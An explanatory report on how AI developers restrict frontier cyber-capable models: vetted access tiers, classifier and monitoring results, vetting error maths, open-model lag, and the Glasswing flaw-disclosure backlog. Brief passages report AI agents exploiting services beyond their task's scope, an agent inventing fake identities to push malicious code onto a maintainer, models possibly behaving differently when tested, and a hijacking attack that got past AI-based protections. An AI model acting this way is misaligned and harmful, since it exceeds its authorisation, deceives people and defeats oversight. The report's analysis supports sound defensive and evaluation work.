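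Limiting outgoing data protects a model's weights better than it protects training techniques. At 20 kilobytes a second, stealing 2 terabytes of weights takes years, but sending out a two-page description of a new technique takes less than a second. An employee can also remember the technique and pass it on. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that spying through people and mistakes by staff were highly feasible routes for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. Many leaks wouldn't involve a spy, because researchers reveal too much in conference talks and casual conversation.

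The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people and few machines have a complete insight. It has worked for many government secrets, but AI researchers make progress partly by discussing one another's results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that developers can manage the lower levels with familiar business practices, such as classifying documents and separating networks. At the top two levels, they expect security to conflict with productivity more than it does for weights, because the restrictions have to cover people's daily work and not only a file.

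Leaked insights can save a state a lot of computing power. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a state whose methods were two years behind would need about eight times as much computing power as the original developer to match its model. If it stole the missing techniques, it would need only as much as the developer. This rate is an average from past models and may not hold for current ones, but it suggests why a state short of advanced chips would want the methods as well as the weights.

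This makes guarding weights less valuable but still worthwhile, since a thief can use stolen weights without training anything. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind them, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weight security as the foundation for protecting insights. They think a developer might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its insights if it believes the weights are the more likely target.

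How much a developer gains from guarding a model's weights depends on who might steal them. Guarding the weights provides most of the protection against a criminal group that could never train a frontier model, because the methods alone would be of little use to it. A rich state with its own AI laboratories could use the methods to build a comparable model. Guarding the weights would mainly delay such a state, and the delay would be shorter if the methods leaked.

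## Do vetted access programmes separate defenders from attackers?

Vetted access programmes probably keep out most casual attackers, but they can't reliably detect a skilled one with genuine credentials. Anthropic and OpenAI both run large programmes for cybersecurity. They have released figures on how their models behave at each level of access, but these figures don't measure how often the companies wrongly approve or refuse applicants.

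Vetting matters in cybersecurity because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a known flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working attack on the flaw. With vetted access, the model writes the attack, because a defender can use it to check that a patch works. It still refuses to try the attack on a live machine, which only GPT-5.5-Cyber, available to a smaller group, will do. That request contains the target's address but no proof that the user has permission to attack it, so OpenAI has to rely on having approved the right user.

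An attacker who gets through vetting could gain a great deal. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated company network in every completed run (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. AISI had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test therefore doesn't show that these models could break into any well-defended company, but it does suggest that cost would be a minor obstacle for anyone who could use them without safeguards.

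### Anthropic: from Glasswing to three tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations it had chosen, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could test their own defences. In June it admitted 150 more, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model, IDM reported.

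At the time, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to the original Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which was free and loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models if the customer let Anthropic retain data.

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged the two schemes into a new CVP with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards for everyone outside the programme as conservative. They block most cyber work, but people can still use the public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts.

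The lowest tier, Defense Access, is for people who investigate break-ins, analyse malware or check whether a suspected flaw is real. According to Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals can apply with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests that it uses multifactor login and replaces its API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. Both individuals and organisations describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

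Red Team Access also permits authorised attacks on a customer's own systems, or on a client's if Anthropic separately approves that service. Only organisations can apply. A security testing firm needs one recognised credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. An in-house team must document its organisation's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays.

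Specialized Access is for testing systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets, such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. Even a company that runs a power station has to show what it needs to do that Red Team Access doesn't allow. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without reapproval for the models they already use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

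Anthropic therefore relies mostly on classifiers at the lowest tier and mostly on vetting at the highest. This is sensible, since a quick identity check would be poor protection for a model with few blocks, but it makes vetting mistakes much more serious at the upper tiers.

### OpenAI: from Trusted Access to Daybreak

In May 2026, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme had three levels of access to GPT-5.5: the default, a version with fewer blocks for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests. At the middle level, OpenAI still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

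In August OpenAI reorganised vetted access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models without the usual cyber classifiers, although the models themselves still refuse some requests. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity, partly by training them to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the controls for both tiers as identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on approved use and legal attestations. Since September, individual members have had to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device, so a stolen password alone isn't enough.

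According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for Red requires a separate decision from approval for Blue. Blue approval covers only a specific person or service, project, model and product. If OpenAI's systems detect suspicious activity, the company can temporarily suspend the customer. It may suspend a whole organisation if the organisation doesn't give each user a separate identifier.

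In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the model went first to selected Red customers, while the older GPT-5.6 Cyber became available to all Red customers. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved networks, so someone with only a stolen key shouldn't be able to use it from another network.

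An attacker wrongly approved for GPT-6 Cyber would get a model that refuses less and is also better at some attacks than the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said in May that it had trained the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. But GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 42.4% for Astra, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

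The table compares the five current tiers, using the companies' rules and news reports about them.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What the company checks | What it unlocks | What it still blocks or bans | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Security staff, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Identity or business registration, description of work, attested account security | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Most multistage attacks | Required, with some exemptions |
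| Anthropic Red Team Access | Testing firms, in-house and government red teams; up to 75 users each | The above, plus professional evidence, attested background checks and controlled devices | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Ransomware deployment, tests of high-risk safety systems | Required, with some exemptions |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems; up to 25 users each | The above, plus an in-depth review with the US government | Tests of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage | Required, with some exemptions |
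| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Identity, account security, legal attestations | Finding flaws, malware analysis, checking patches | Advanced attacks, which the model usually refuses | Monitoring; no automatic exemption from data retention |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Approved users who do advanced research or attack testing | The above, with separate approval | Building and testing attacks with specialised models | Unauthorised targets; for GPT-6 Cyber, requests that could severely harm essential services | Monitoring; no automatic exemption from data retention |

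Some entries in the fifth column are rules rather than technical barriers. For example, Anthropic bans extortion in every tier, but a model may be unable to distinguish the early steps of an extortion attempt from an authorised test.

### What the checks can establish

Identity checks work best against people who don't want to give their names. An opportunist who hopes to extort money from a hospital is unlikely to send Anthropic a passport and a selfie. The checks are weaker against someone with a stolen identity, and weaker still against an intelligence service that can issue real passports and register real companies.

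Most of the professional evidence for Red Team Access shows that applicants are skilled, but a criminal may be skilled too. The evidence still makes deception harder, because a criminal group would need a company at least a year old, certified staff and records of plausible work, all of which an honest testing firm already has. The requirements should therefore deter small groups more than states, which can wait.

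The companies also have to take some answers on trust. When a customer attests that it runs background checks, Anthropic relies on the customer's honesty and on the quality of those checks. A promise that somebody will authorise each future test is even harder to verify, because nobody has chosen the targets yet. Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. But a registry entry can show only that a firm exists and holds a certificate.

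Monitoring after approval is an important protection against a well-prepared attacker, because a person with an impeccable certificate can still attack a company that never hired them. The developer needs records of what customers do to detect this, which is why Anthropic requires data retention by default.

The exemptions weaken this protection. Customers who already have a retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use every CVP model for internal work without their data being kept. Only exempt customers can currently use the programme on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that can't yet support human review of automated warnings. A bank may have good reasons not to want records of its security flaws stored elsewhere, but without those records Anthropic will find it harder to investigate if one of the bank's employees misuses the model. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies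 keep the data in cloud storage that they control, with safeguards against misuse. OpenAI partly compensates for the missing records by blocking individual suspicious requests from exempt customers.

### What the classifier tests show

In a published comparison of its own safeguards, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, a test of multistage cyber operations, and let the model try each one five times under each tier's safeguards. The first three rows come from Help Net Security. The last row comes from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), which says the result represents Specialized Access.

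| Safeguards | Trials blocked | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| No CVP access | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| No safeguards | None | 67.6% |

The public safeguards did well, although 50 trials can't rule out a modest failure rate. If operations really succeeded 6% of the time, there would still be about a 4.5% chance (0.94⁵⁰) that none would succeed in 50 trials. This calculation assumes that the trials were independent, and five attempts at the same challenge probably weren't. Real attackers may also do better than the benchmark suggests, because they can reword a blocked request or split it into smaller ones.

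Under Defense Access, every trial that escaped the classifiers succeeded. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 57%. The attacker would also trigger about nine blocks on average, which should attract attention if anyone is monitoring the account. Classifiers and monitoring therefore work better together than alone.

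With Red Team Access, the model succeeded almost exactly as often as it did with no safeguards, so the remaining real-time blocks evidently didn't apply to the operations in the benchmark. Honest red teams need this level of access, but the classifiers would do little to stop a dishonest team from carrying out similar operations.

OpenAI reports a similar jump between tiers. It measured how often its models complete advanced cybersecurity requests, such as getting around a login system or chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Daybreak Red. The previous specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its refusals. Digital Trends' *AI agents are already breaking the rules in cyber tests* concludes that OpenAI is increasingly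 relying on controlling access rather than on model refusals.

These tests show that the tiers allow different things, but not how well a classifier separates honest users from dishonest ones. A classifier that blocked every request would also have stopped all 50 of Anthropic's public trials. To judge the separation, outsiders need to know how often the classifier blocks permitted work. Anthropic admits that approved users may still run into such blocks, and OpenAI says it expects its checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, but neither statement gives a rate.

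Government tests have not settled the question either. AISI switched off the safeguards for its December test to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack got past several AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time. This is good evidence that outside testers find weaknesses a developer misses, but CAISI was testing whether an outsider could take over an honest user's agent, not whether OpenAI could identify a malicious customer.

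### What the 0.07% figure measures

OpenAI's best-looking statistic for GPT-6 Cyber is easy to misread because it measures the model's conduct, not the user's honesty. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, an improvement by a factor of about 79.

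OpenAI modelled the test, ExploitGym Honeypot, on the July break-in at Hugging Face. It measures whether a model working on an authorised task exploits a service outside that task's scope. The 0.07% figure comes from runs without the safety instructions OpenAI gives the model in actual use. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided the forbidden service every time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

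Suppose a criminal with Daybreak Red access describes a hospital's network as the authorised target. A model that attacks only that network has stayed in bounds, even though the user had no right to attack it. The honeypot result is therefore relevant to a different danger, that a model working for an honest defender attacks someone else's network. OpenAI says it also monitors for actions outside a user's authorisation, but the result doesn't show how well this monitoring works when the user lies about being authorised.

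Even for accidents, the 0.07% rate needs caution, because a million similar runs would include about 700 out-of-bounds attacks. The result is also OpenAI's own, and International Business Times Australia notes that independent verification is limited. The Insider, citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI still worries that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

AISI has independent evidence of the same kind of conduct from a different test and other models. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, according to Digital Trends. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions and another laboratory's models took the rest. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so its rate isn't comparable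 with the honeypot figures.

### Partners and contractors as a weak point

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview to a few chosen organisations, and people without authorisation used it that same month. This drew attention to partners and contractors, who can have legitimate access that the developer doesn't directly supervise. A developer that approves a company also trusts it to choose the right employees, supervise its suppliers and protect everyone's login.

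The risk grows with the number of people involved, even if every organisation is honest. Suppose 200 organisations each give 25 people access, and each person has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of misusing it or losing control of an account. With 5,000 people, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%. Checking the organisations more thoroughly would barely change this unless it also made their staff and accounts more secure.

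Several rules in the October programme would reduce this risk. Red Team and Specialized customers may add only members of the team named in their application, and those people must use company accounts on devices that the organisation controls. If a customer exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. A company can't share its access with an outside testing firm, which should apply for itself. Defense Access customers' API keys are replaced weekly, which limits how long a stolen key works, and Anthropic plans to end the use of these keys in that tier in December.

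Anthropic lets an approved security firm use Claude to work for clients if the firm's own staff operate the model and review what they deliver. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model themselves with loosened safeguards. If it did, one approved firm could give access to thousands of people whom Anthropic had never checked.

None of this fully protects against a dishonest employee on the approved team. But Anthropic can cut off an unauthorised user once it notices them, so the damage depends largely on how quickly it does so.

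### Why a screen can't admit every defender and no attackers

Malicious applicants are probably rare, which makes even accurate vetting harder than it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 applicants are malicious, and that reviewers catch 95% of them but wrongly refuse 2% of the honest applicants.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
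| Admitted | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Five attackers gain access, and the reviewers turn away 1,998 honest people. Only 95 (about 4.5%) of the 2,093 people they refuse are malicious. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that someone is malicious, even though the reviewers make the right decision 98% of the time.

The result depends heavily on how many attackers apply, which developers don't know. If 1,000 of the 100,000 applicants were attackers, 50 of them would get in, and about a third of the applicants refused would be attackers. A developer that sees few attackers among its refusals can't tell whether few applied or many got through.

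Suppose the developer now insists on admitting no attackers. The five who passed are the hardest to detect, perhaps because they have real jobs at legitimate companies. If they look exactly like the 97,902 honest people who also passed, any further rule based on the same information will exclude both groups at the same rate, so the developer can reduce the risk only by admitting fewer people.

If the developer admits a random fraction f of the applicants who passed vetting, the chance that all five attackers stay out is (1 − f)⁵. For a 95% chance, f can be only about 1%, so the developer can admit about 1,000 of the 99,900 honest applicants. For a 99% chance, it can admit about 200, and to be certain of keeping all five out, it must admit nobody.

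A developer can separate attackers from defenders better if it finds new information. Suppose a second check, independent of the first, also catches 95% of attackers and refuses 2% of honest people. It would reduce the expected number of attackers admitted from five to 0.25, but it would also turn away another 1,958 honest applicants. There would still be about a 23% chance that at least one attacker got in, but this is a large improvement for refusing a fairly small share of honest applicants.

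Independent checks are hard to find. A spy with a real job at a real security firm can fill in the application truthfully, and so may pass the identity, business and background checks alike. Monitoring what users do after approval provides different information, so it is probably more useful than asking applicants for another document.

Repeated applications can also weaken vetting. Anthropic allows refused applicants to try again after seven days, which helps honest people who sent the wrong certificate. If an attacker applied every week with an independent 5% chance of approval each time, the chance of at least one approval in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Reviewers can prevent most of this increase by keeping earlier applications on file and asking what has changed.

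Tiers limit what attackers can do once they get in. If each of the five attempted one operation like those in Anthropic's benchmark and succeeded at the benchmark rate, they would complete an average of 0.4 operations between them with Defense Access and 3.4 with Red Team Access. A developer can therefore reasonably accept more vetting errors at the lower tier, where it can also serve far more people. OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals already take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, so it can't investigate each one as thoroughly as Anthropic could its first 50 partners.

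A developer can also help defenders without giving them access to the model. In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that uses its strongest models to scan open-source projects for flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers receive the results without needing access to a less restricted model, so Anthropic has fewer people to vet for that purpose. This works well for finding flaws in public code, but a red team has to direct the model as the test develops, and a company may not want to send its private code to anyone.

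## How much time restriction buys and how it is used

Restricting the most capable models has recently given defenders roughly four to seven months before anyone can download a model with similar hacking ability. In 2026, Anthropic used that time to find tens of thousands of possible flaws in open-source software. By November, its maintainers had fixed only a few hundred.

### Measuring the lag

The research organisation Epoch AI measures the capability lag in general ability by combining models' results on many tests into a single score and checking how long ago a closed model reached the best open model's score. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of 8 points since January 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in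 April 2026, a score that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

The estimated lag for any one model is rough. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes both GPT-5, then eight months old, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6. The average lag has changed little, though: *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Emberson, 2025) put it only a month lower.

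Public tests may make open models look better than they are, because developers can train for the tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a gap measured at four months would be nearly eight. Private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside providers to keep their questions secret, and a provider may run a model badly.

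AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026, reports direct tests of hacking ability in two Chinese open-weight models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. The models also attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier even when it was new.

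AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits the best open model better than it fits both. The lag was six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

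In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months, at the upper end of AISI's range, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this isn't good evidence that the lag has grown since July.

If a lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos, which Anthropic gave to its first partners in April 2026, a downloadable equivalent would arrive between August and November. AISI warns against using its results to make this prediction, because Mythos and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and open models might take longer to match them.

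None of these estimates applies to biology. Epoch's general score mixes many abilities, and AISI says its cyber results support no inference about other abilities. A developer can train a model to hack by letting it attack test programs millions of times, because a computer can immediately check whether each attack worked, whereas a laboratory experiment may take days. Some developers also deliberately remove dangerous biology from their training data. An open model that is four months behind in hacking could therefore be much further behind in virology, or less far behind.

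AISI's biology and chemistry tests compare models with human experts, so they don't show how far open models trail closed ones. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models matched its experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and have since outscored them by as much as 60%. The lag between open and closed models is a poor guide to when a particular attack becomes possible because, as Toner argues, an attacker needs a model good enough for the attack, not the best one available.

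### Catching up by distillation

A developer can catch up cheaply by distilling a stronger model, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. In a hypothetical case, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at $20 per million tokens, would cost $20,000. If the developer spread the requests evenly across 1,000 accounts for a month, each account would send about 33 a day, which looks much like ordinary use.

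In July 2026 US officials accused Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, of distilling American models, but outsiders still can't tell how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3's abilities. The model's uneven performance provides some indirect evidence. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested how far models could get towards a working attack on each of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, though it had outperformed some of them on other tests. It suggests that distillation may explain the difference. This is plausible because a model can learn only from the answers it gets, and American models refuse many hacking requests.

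But Moonshot may have put less effort into training the model to hack, or more into doing well on the most publicized tests. Either would produce the same pattern without any distillation. Logs showing who sent the questions would be much better evidence, and only the American developers have them.

If distillation explains the pattern, classifiers and vetting would lengthen the lag in hacking by keeping answers about hacking away from most accounts. They would do little to lengthen the lag in ordinary programming, because AI developers sell programming answers to everyone.

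### What Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos, is the best-documented attempt to use the time gained by restricting access. While partners scanned their own systems, Anthropic scanned open-source software, which companies and governments everywhere build into their products. The table gives totals for the open-source work as of 2 November, taken from Anthropic's dashboard (2026). A candidate is a possible flaw that one of Anthropic's models has reported.

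| Stage | Number | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

Maintainers had patched 12.4% of the flaws reported to them. So the share of candidates patched is low mostly because Anthropic had dropped or not yet reported 87% of them.

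Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted fewer fixes in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of flaws that the company has reported or plans to report. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the ledger had 7,349 entries, including 1,654 duplicates and another 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. The remaining 5,276 are 13.9% of the candidates. The ledger listed 217 as fixed, which is 4.1% of the 5,276 and 0.57% of the candidates.

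The magazine gets two percentages wrong. It says that less than 0.5% of the candidates were fixed, and that the 4,866 reported flaws are almost 13% of the 5,276. Those flaws are actually 92% of the 5,276 and about 13% of all the candidates. The magazine also describes the 5,276 as validated, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an independent check and warns that these may include false alarms.

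It isn't clear why the dashboard shows 629 patches and the ledger only 217. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw, but this delay doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Garrity reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the dashboard already showed 421 patches around the end of August, more than 45 days before November. Garrity suspects nobody reviews the ledger carefully enough. The dashboard's figure is probably closer to the number of flaws fixed, though outsiders can't check it entry by entry.

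Even on the dashboard's figures, Anthropic is finding flaws much faster than maintainers are fixing them. Between late August and 2 November it added 11,813 candidates, while the number of patches rose by 208, or about one patch for every 57 new candidates. At that rate, roughly three patches a day, maintainers would need about four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws that remain unpatched. Some of those reports need no patch because they are wrong or describe something harmless, so the real backlog is smaller.

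Glasswing's partners may have done better with their own code. The technology blog devtake reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May and fixed about 2,100 of them, or 21%. In April, Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws Mythos had found. A company that scans its own product can assign paid staff to the repairs and doesn't have to persuade an outside maintainer to read its report.

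The programme's own rules also wasted some of the interval. Quartz (2026) reports that partners could not share their findings with regulators, industry bodies or the public until Anthropic changed the terms in May. That was about five weeks after the launch. If a partner found a flaw in software that its competitors also used, only organisations inside the programme could use those weeks to protect themselves.

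### Who does the checking

Anthropic says that human review is the limiting step. Six outside firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. The company has many confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet reported because the reviewers lack the capacity. OSS Scanner, a service it launched in October, leaves maintainers to check the results themselves. Anthropic said in October that it had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk.

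By 2 November the number of unchecked reports had fallen to 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reports had turned out to duplicate the company's other findings, and that Anthropic had also stopped counting some reports it had withdrawn. Maintainers may already have spent time on those reports.

Critics say Anthropic is shifting the work to software maintainers, who are often unpaid. Garrity describes Glasswing as "overwhelming" maintainers with "underwhelming findings", though he considers AI a valuable tool for finding flaws. His analysis of the ledger around the end of August supports part of the complaint. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, so a maintainer who trusts Claude's ratings will treat many ordinary flaws as urgent.

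Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, has published a detailed account of what the reports are like to receive. In May, he described a Mythos scan of curl under the title *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). It had reported five, but three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug, meaning an error that attackers can't exploit. A second curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS Scanner in October. On 5 November Anthropic sent 45 reports, rating one flaw medium and the rest low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

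| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaw, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. But Stenberg considers the reports high quality overall, because 41 of the 45 identified something worth fixing. He objects that the scanner far too often labels bugs as security flaws. If each report takes an hour to assess, the maintainers spend nine hours for each real security flaw, and all of those flaws are minor. Stenberg says it would be reasonable for curl to reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

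The 11% figure for curl and the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed measure different things. Anthropic has the firms concentrate on serious flaws, and its rate counts duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. The curl reports hadn't been through that review, and curl has recently become stricter about what it calls a security flaw. Curl is also a single, unusually well-examined project, so 11% may be too low for neglected software.

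Anthropic and its critics largely agree that people can't check and repair flaws as quickly as models find them. Sending maintainers unchecked reports gets the reports to them sooner, but it doesn't add people to do the work. Paying more reviewers and maintainers would help more, as would better severity ratings, which would let maintainers start with the flaws that attackers could exploit in practice.

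Curl also shows that a well-run project can move quickly when a report is important. According to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), its maintainers brought their October release forward by a few weeks after learning of one significant flaw and fixed 21 less serious ones in the same version.

### Thirty days instead of ninety

People who find a flaw usually tell the maintainer privately and set a date for publishing the details. This gives the maintainer time to fix the flaw and a reason not to delay. The March 2026 version of Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) used the usual 90-day deadline. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that, for flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, the company will allow 30 days for high- or critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others. Anthropic will also publish full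 technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. If attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline remains seven days.

Anthropic explained the change by saying that the old deadlines assumed that people would write the fixes at human speed, and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. The company wrote that "neither assumption holds today", because if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

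The second reason strongly affects how long a maintainer can safely wait. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each month of independently finding a given flaw. They then have about a 3% chance of finding it within 90 days, compared with 1% within 30 days, so the longer deadline adds little danger. If the monthly chance is 10%, the figures are 27% and 10%, and the two extra months add much more danger.

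Some evidence suggests that other people find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Stenberg thinks that if the curl project hadn't asked for its scan, someone else would probably have found and reported the same problems, since many people now have capable models and tools. Neither observation shows how often others find the same flaws. The 18 patches came from people trying to help, but criminals can search the same public code.

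Rediscovery also weakens the case for withholding a model. Even if a developer keeps Mythos private, a weaker model may find some of the same flaws. For those flaws, the time gained by withholding the model is shorter than the capability lag and may already be over.

The new deadline will help only if maintainers can meet it. Some evidently couldn't meet the old 90-day limit, since Anthropic is currently giving maintainers another 30 days to fix serious flaws that have passed it. If Anthropic publishes a flaw before there is a patch, attackers can learn where to look. To reduce this risk, the company says it will include a patch or a temporary fix where possible, and will agree separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure. The policy doesn't cover findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner.

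Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, is making a similar change more slowly. It will cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. It applies one deadline to all flaws, reasoning that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it.

### When a few months are enough

A patch protects people only once they install it, and publishing one can help attackers in the meantime. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before they send the update to users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had done this with Firefox, producing working attacks for six releases at about $1,000 each. Anthropic noted in June that much of the real harm in cybersecurity comes from publicly known flaws that only some users have patched.

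A delay does the most good when defenders can find a flaw, fix it and install the fix before attackers get a comparable model. Suppose attackers will have one in six months. A browser company might need a month to write a fix and two weeks to deliver it automatically, so its users would be protected from the flaw with more than four months to spare. A hospital might wait a month for the manufacturer's fix and then take a year to install it on all its equipment, which would leave the hospital exposed for seven months.

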